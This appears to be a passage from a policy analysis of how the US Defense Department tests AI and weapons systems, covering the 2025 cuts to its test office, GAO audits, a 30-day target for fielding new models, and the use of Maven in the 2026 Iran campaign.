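The Department of Defense manual requires the programme manager to provide the test team with the relevant datasets, trained models and data rights, which a vendor may prefer to keep. It also directs testers to help shape contracts so that they can access the developer's computing environment and see how the model was trained. But the manual can't by itself change a signed contract, and buying the rights later may be expensive. Three months after the manual took effect, CNAS was still recommending that contracts require vendors to share information about their designs, partly to avoid "hidden AI" that users and testers don't know about. This suggests that such terms were not yet routine, though it doesn't show how often testers lacked what they needed.

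Tools for testing models were more advanced than tools for testing whole systems. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023) found that academic researchers had paid little attention to the stages after model testing, which include the integrated tests the manual requires. It also found that digital methods for testing lagged behind those for design. By 2024 the Center's researchers had built prototype software for combining old and new test results and for choosing test data that cover a given range of conditions. CNAS still saw a need for shared, validated simulation tools so that each programme would not have to build its own.

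Physical ranges were in worse shape. The Defense Science Board counted about $6.5 billion in unfunded construction projects at test facilities. Clearing that backlog would take 65 years at $100 million a year, which is slightly less than recent annual spending. The Board hoped digital testing would reduce the need for some of this construction.

DoD also resisted some changes to its general testing policy. GAO, Congress's audit agency, recommended that the policy require repeated testing, continuing input from users, and a role for testers in shaping acquisition strategies. DoD agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

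Staffing was probably the hardest requirement to meet quickly. The manual requires each programme's test team to include experts in AI or autonomy, learning models and the related data. But the Board had found that DoD struggled to hire and keep testers. It had also found that the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers and testers, was still developing its course on testing AI. The manual assigns the work to programme offices and test organisations without giving them more staff. The 2025 cuts also reduced DOT&E's staff.

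## Cuts to the test office and a 30-day target for new models, 2025 and 2026

On 27 May 2025, less than six months after DOT&E's manual on AI took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and gave officials seven days to end all its contractor support. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth reshaping Pentagon’s weapons testing oversight office, cutting staff positions*, he cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office and blamed them for slowing the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year.

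The Pentagon said in a press release that the order would give the services and combatant commands "greater trust". Congress had created DOT&E because it did not want to rely on the services' judgement alone.

Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) that DOT&E's scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense". He thought the office was useful but burdensome. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, called DOT&E "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly. He said the Air Force's own test centre might lack the clout to get a flaw fixed, whereas Congress and the press read DOT&E's annual report.

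Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist at DOT&E, conceded that the office had taken on "unstated functions", such as looking for new testing technology. He said the services did not have the staff to take over that work. Losing this work probably matters more for AI than for armoured vehicles, because testers are still working out how to test AI.

### Fewer testers, fewer programmes

A year later, GAO, Congress's auditor, measured the effects. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of DOT&E.

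| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of posts before the cuts is uncertain. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher figure from the same audit, 126 authorised posts, 106 of them filled. The table may leave out some units that the order abolished. By January 2026 DOT&E had about half as many posts as before on the lower count, and just over a third on the higher one.

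The order removed at most 96 civilian posts, and Air & Space Forces Magazine put the number of contractors at between 100 and 200. A $300 million saving would come to at least $1 million for each of these people, so the estimate either includes a good deal besides pay or is too high. In August 2026 Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth for the analysis behind the estimate. As of May, DoD had given no justification for the reorganisation, according to Senator Warren's office (2026).

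The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The cuts do not explain the whole drop. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) lists the reasons GAO found: some programmes had finished testing, DoD had cancelled or merged others, and DOT&E had decided that some no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff still had more to do. DOT&E had about three programmes per civilian post before the order, nearly six just after it and just under four by January, based on the table's figures. It also no longer had the contractors who had supplied much of the analysis.

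DOT&E's action officers, who each assess particular programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare as one gap, the same field in which the Defense Science Board had found its hardest case. When the contractor support stopped, officers also lost access to stored test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, keeps those data for DoD, and DOT&E would need them to shorten new trials by reusing old ones.

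The officers said the cuts raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". GAO did not identify any weapon that had done so. Its evidence came largely from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs and who had reason to stress the harm. But undocumented shortfalls are hard for auditors to find, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that the cuts were harmless.

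The officers also worried that the services would use the middle tier to avoid operational and live fire tests. In fiscal 2024 Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million to watch more middle-tier projects. By February 2026 DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of about 110 such projects.

### Whether less testing means faster delivery

DOT&E's two previous directors replied to the order in September 2025 in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025). They argued, as WestExec had in 2020, that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they do not know. They added that users can also make the opposite mistake with untested AI, by trusting confident answers that are wrong.

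They wanted testing to change, with units receiving small updates, trying them alongside proven systems and being able to reverse them. They also wanted software to generate test scenarios and run tests across many laboratories at once. But they objected that DoD was dismissing testers before it had reliable automated tools to replace them. Both men had led the test office and so had an interest in defending it, though Guertin had also run acquisition for the Navy, where his programs were the subject of the office's reports. They gave no example of a system that commanders had refused to use for lack of testing.

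An earlier GAO audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), has better evidence on what causes delay. It reported that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing, but the auditors thought testing more often exposed plans that had been unrealistic from the start. Cancelling a test in such cases would get the weapon to troops sooner but leave its problems unfixed.

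The testing system itself causes some delay, which DoD could fix without dropping any tests. Air Force testers said they had sometimes spent an extra year negotiating with contractors for models and data, and had traditionally withheld findings from programmes until someone signed the final report. Officials from nearly half the programmes GAO examined had not asked testers for advice when writing their acquisition strategies.

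DoD has been slow to change its testing policies. It required testing in short, repeated rounds for software bought through the software route, but not generally for major weapon programmes or the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons. The research and engineering office had described testing as a "continuum" since 2023, but GAO found the idea in neither policy nor practice, though the office had drafted revisions. According to Senator Warren's office, DoD and the services had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

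Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, led DOT&E after Hegseth's order. Amy Henninger, a former official in the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate, has led it since 23 March 2026. As a nominee, she favoured combining developmental and operational testing and automating more of both, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Nominee Favors DT/OT Integration and Increased Automation*. Her position fits the office's existing plan to pool test data from different sources.

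Combined testing could spare a programme from flying the same mission twice, but it also has the people who help fix a system working alongside those who grade it. Henninger told senators she wanted the office to go "beyond merely validating programs". If DOT&E helps speed up a programme, it will need to keep its final assessment separate, and with 45 posts it has few people to split between the two jobs.

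### Thirty days from release to deployment

In an AI strategy addressed to senior leaders on 9 January, Hegseth set a much faster schedule (Department of War, 2026). He directed the CDAO to arrange with AI companies for their latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". He also asked for model "objectivity" to be a primary criterion and gave the CDAO 90 days to develop benchmarks for it, but he did not make any measure of reliability a primary criterion.

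Hegseth also ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, security approvals, testing, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing rules among the obstacles. He may instead have meant obstacles within testing, such as slow paperwork, because the list also includes data sharing, which is not itself an obstacle to AI.

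A Barrier Removal Board, run by the under secretary for research and engineering, meets monthly and may waive any requirement that is not in statute. It cannot cancel a major weapon programme's operational test, which statute requires, but it can apparently set aside the DoD instructions and manuals that govern the testing of most AI software. The same under secretary writes DoD's policy on developmental testing, so one official can both make a rule and excuse a programme from it. The strategy does not mention DOT&E or require the board to publish its waivers.

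A power to waive rules can be useful when the rules are out of date, but it also lets each programme bargain over a test that all of them would otherwise have to take. Somebody has to know enough to tell a pointless test from a necessary one, and DoD created the board seven months after dismissing many of the people who could have advised it.

For chatbots and similar systems there was less to waive, because DOT&E's manual had left out generative AI.

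### The case for speed

The argument for a 30-day target starts with the harm that delay can cause. Suppose an intelligence unit uses a model that misreads 8% of documents, and a company releases one that misreads 4%. If testing took six months, the unit would have twice as many errors during that time as it would with the new model, and a cautious tester would be responsible for the extra errors. Hegseth wrote more generally that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

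Hegseth drew a stronger conclusion, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how far a model does what its designers and users intend, but officials also use it to mean agreement between offices. Hegseth did not say which he meant. If he meant agreement, he was telling subordinates to stop waiting for consensus, which is far less alarming.

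In a speech at SpaceX, he called barriers in testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Two months earlier, he had said that DoD meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This trade makes sense if a hurried purchase fails before combat, when DoD loses only money, but if a model's faults first appear in combat, buying it in a hurry has increased operational risk.

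The strategy's last argument is that use teaches more than testing. Hegseth wanted feedback from operators "within days not years" and updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Future funding would depend mainly on measures of how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Field use exposes failures that testers never imagined, but usage figures rise when people trust a tool, whether or not that trust is justified.

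Thirty days is enough for some tests, such as comparing how accurately two models sort documents. Testers would need about 550 documents with known answers for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 8% and 4%, at the usual 5% significance level. A computer could run both sets in a day. Preparing the documents takes longer, but testers can do that before the model comes out, and keep the answers from the company. A trial with operators who are tired, rushed and inclined to believe the machine would be harder to fit into 30 days. A fixed deadline is therefore more reasonable for sorting documents than for choosing targets, but Hegseth set the same 30 days for both.

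### What the war with Iran showed

DoD's best evidence for its approach comes from Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in early 2026. Cameron Stanley, head of the CDAO, told a House subcommittee in May that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) said that the two systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and that the number of users had grown fourfold. He concluded that the technology had been shown to work and that the question now was how to extend it to three million people.

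Maven grew out of the image-recognition project that DoD began in 2017, and by 2026 it also included a language model. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Stanley's figures show that Maven kept running under heavy use and that commanders were willing to rely on it. That counts against the simplest version of Schmidt and Guertin's argument, because doubts about testing evidently did not stop people from using Maven. The figures do not show how often the system was right. To illustrate, if all 13,000 targets had come from the software, an error rate of one in 1,000 would have meant 13 mistaken strikes, and one in 50 would have meant 260. Stanley could have reported the same total and speed in either case.

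His statement contained no error rates. To judge reliability, Congress would need to know how many proposed targets were wrong, how many of those the analysts caught, and how many real targets the system missed. It would also need the same figures for the older method, because human analysts make mistakes too. The share of proposals that analysts rejected would be especially useful, because a share close to zero would mean that either the software was extremely good or people had stopped checking it. DoD may have good reasons to keep these figures from Iran, but it could give them to Congress in a classified report.

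Maven's history is also an odd example to cite in support of a 30-day schedule. Stanley said that its capabilities "did not emerge overnight" and credited seven years of work, during which engineers sat with analysts and rebuilt the software around their decisions. That history supports working with users early and continuously, but it provides little evidence about a newly arrived general-purpose model.

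### A presidential memorandum and its critics

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which extended the same approach. It called on officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and again set a target of about a month for new models. One of its four pillars was assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful. Kane and Chaudhry objected that the memorandum named no office to provide that assurance and directed no money to it.

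Kane and Chaudhry called the removal of many non-statutory barriers "long overdue", but they argue that DoD has not built the capacity to judge what it is now free to adopt. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, DoD increased the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry saw no matching growth in evaluation staff or equipment. If each of the eight companies released a new model every three months, DoD would have 32 models a year to assess, each under the 30-day target.

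The dispute also bears on independence. Hegseth's strategy requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". A company's limits on how customers use its model are a crude safeguard, and the company has its own interests, but it may know where the model fails. Once DoD removes those limits, it has to find the failures itself.

As evidence that frontier models are unreliable, Kane and Chaudhry cited HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those figures are a poor guide to Maven, because newer models have replaced the ones tested and recalling facts is a different task from ranking targets with current intelligence. The wide range does support their narrower point that reliability depends heavily on the task and the model, so DoD has to measure it for each use.

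They also reported that the department had missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its seven priority AI projects. Stanley had told Congress in May that all seven were under way and that one, a site giving staff access to commercial chatbots, had 1.2 million users. Some projects have therefore fallen behind schedule even with testing rules no longer an obstacle, which suggests that testing was not the only cause of delay.

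### What Congress has done

Section 218 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 lets some programmes skip the initial operational test, but section 904 tells the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties, including contracts with outside research centres. Warren and Norcross read GAO's audit as proof that DoD is not complying. Congress also ordered DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but by May 2026 the office had missed that deadline.

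Outsiders can check less of this now that DOT&E has put its annual reports behind a login for holders of DoD identity cards. Terrill reported that, according to an official, adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of US weaknesses from the reports. The concern has some basis, since software can now combine thousands of scattered details with little effort. But the reports had been public for years, and hiding them now does little about copies that others already have. POGO found the files still on the Pentagon's site in mid-August, though without links to them, and posted its own copies.

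The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill for fiscal 2027 by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. The House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors. Hegseth's order had removed the senior executives from those posts, and the office had given their duties to more junior staff. The executives ranked roughly level with a two-star general, and officials may well need that rank to tell a general that a weapon does not work.

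The bill would also create regional test hubs and a central list of places where DoD could test weapons, including company and university sites, according to a House Armed Services Committee summary. More sites would ease the shortage of range time. GAO had also raised the need for a government-run store of test data that would not depend on a contractor. The list of sites does not provide one, so testers could again lose access to their old results when a contract ends.
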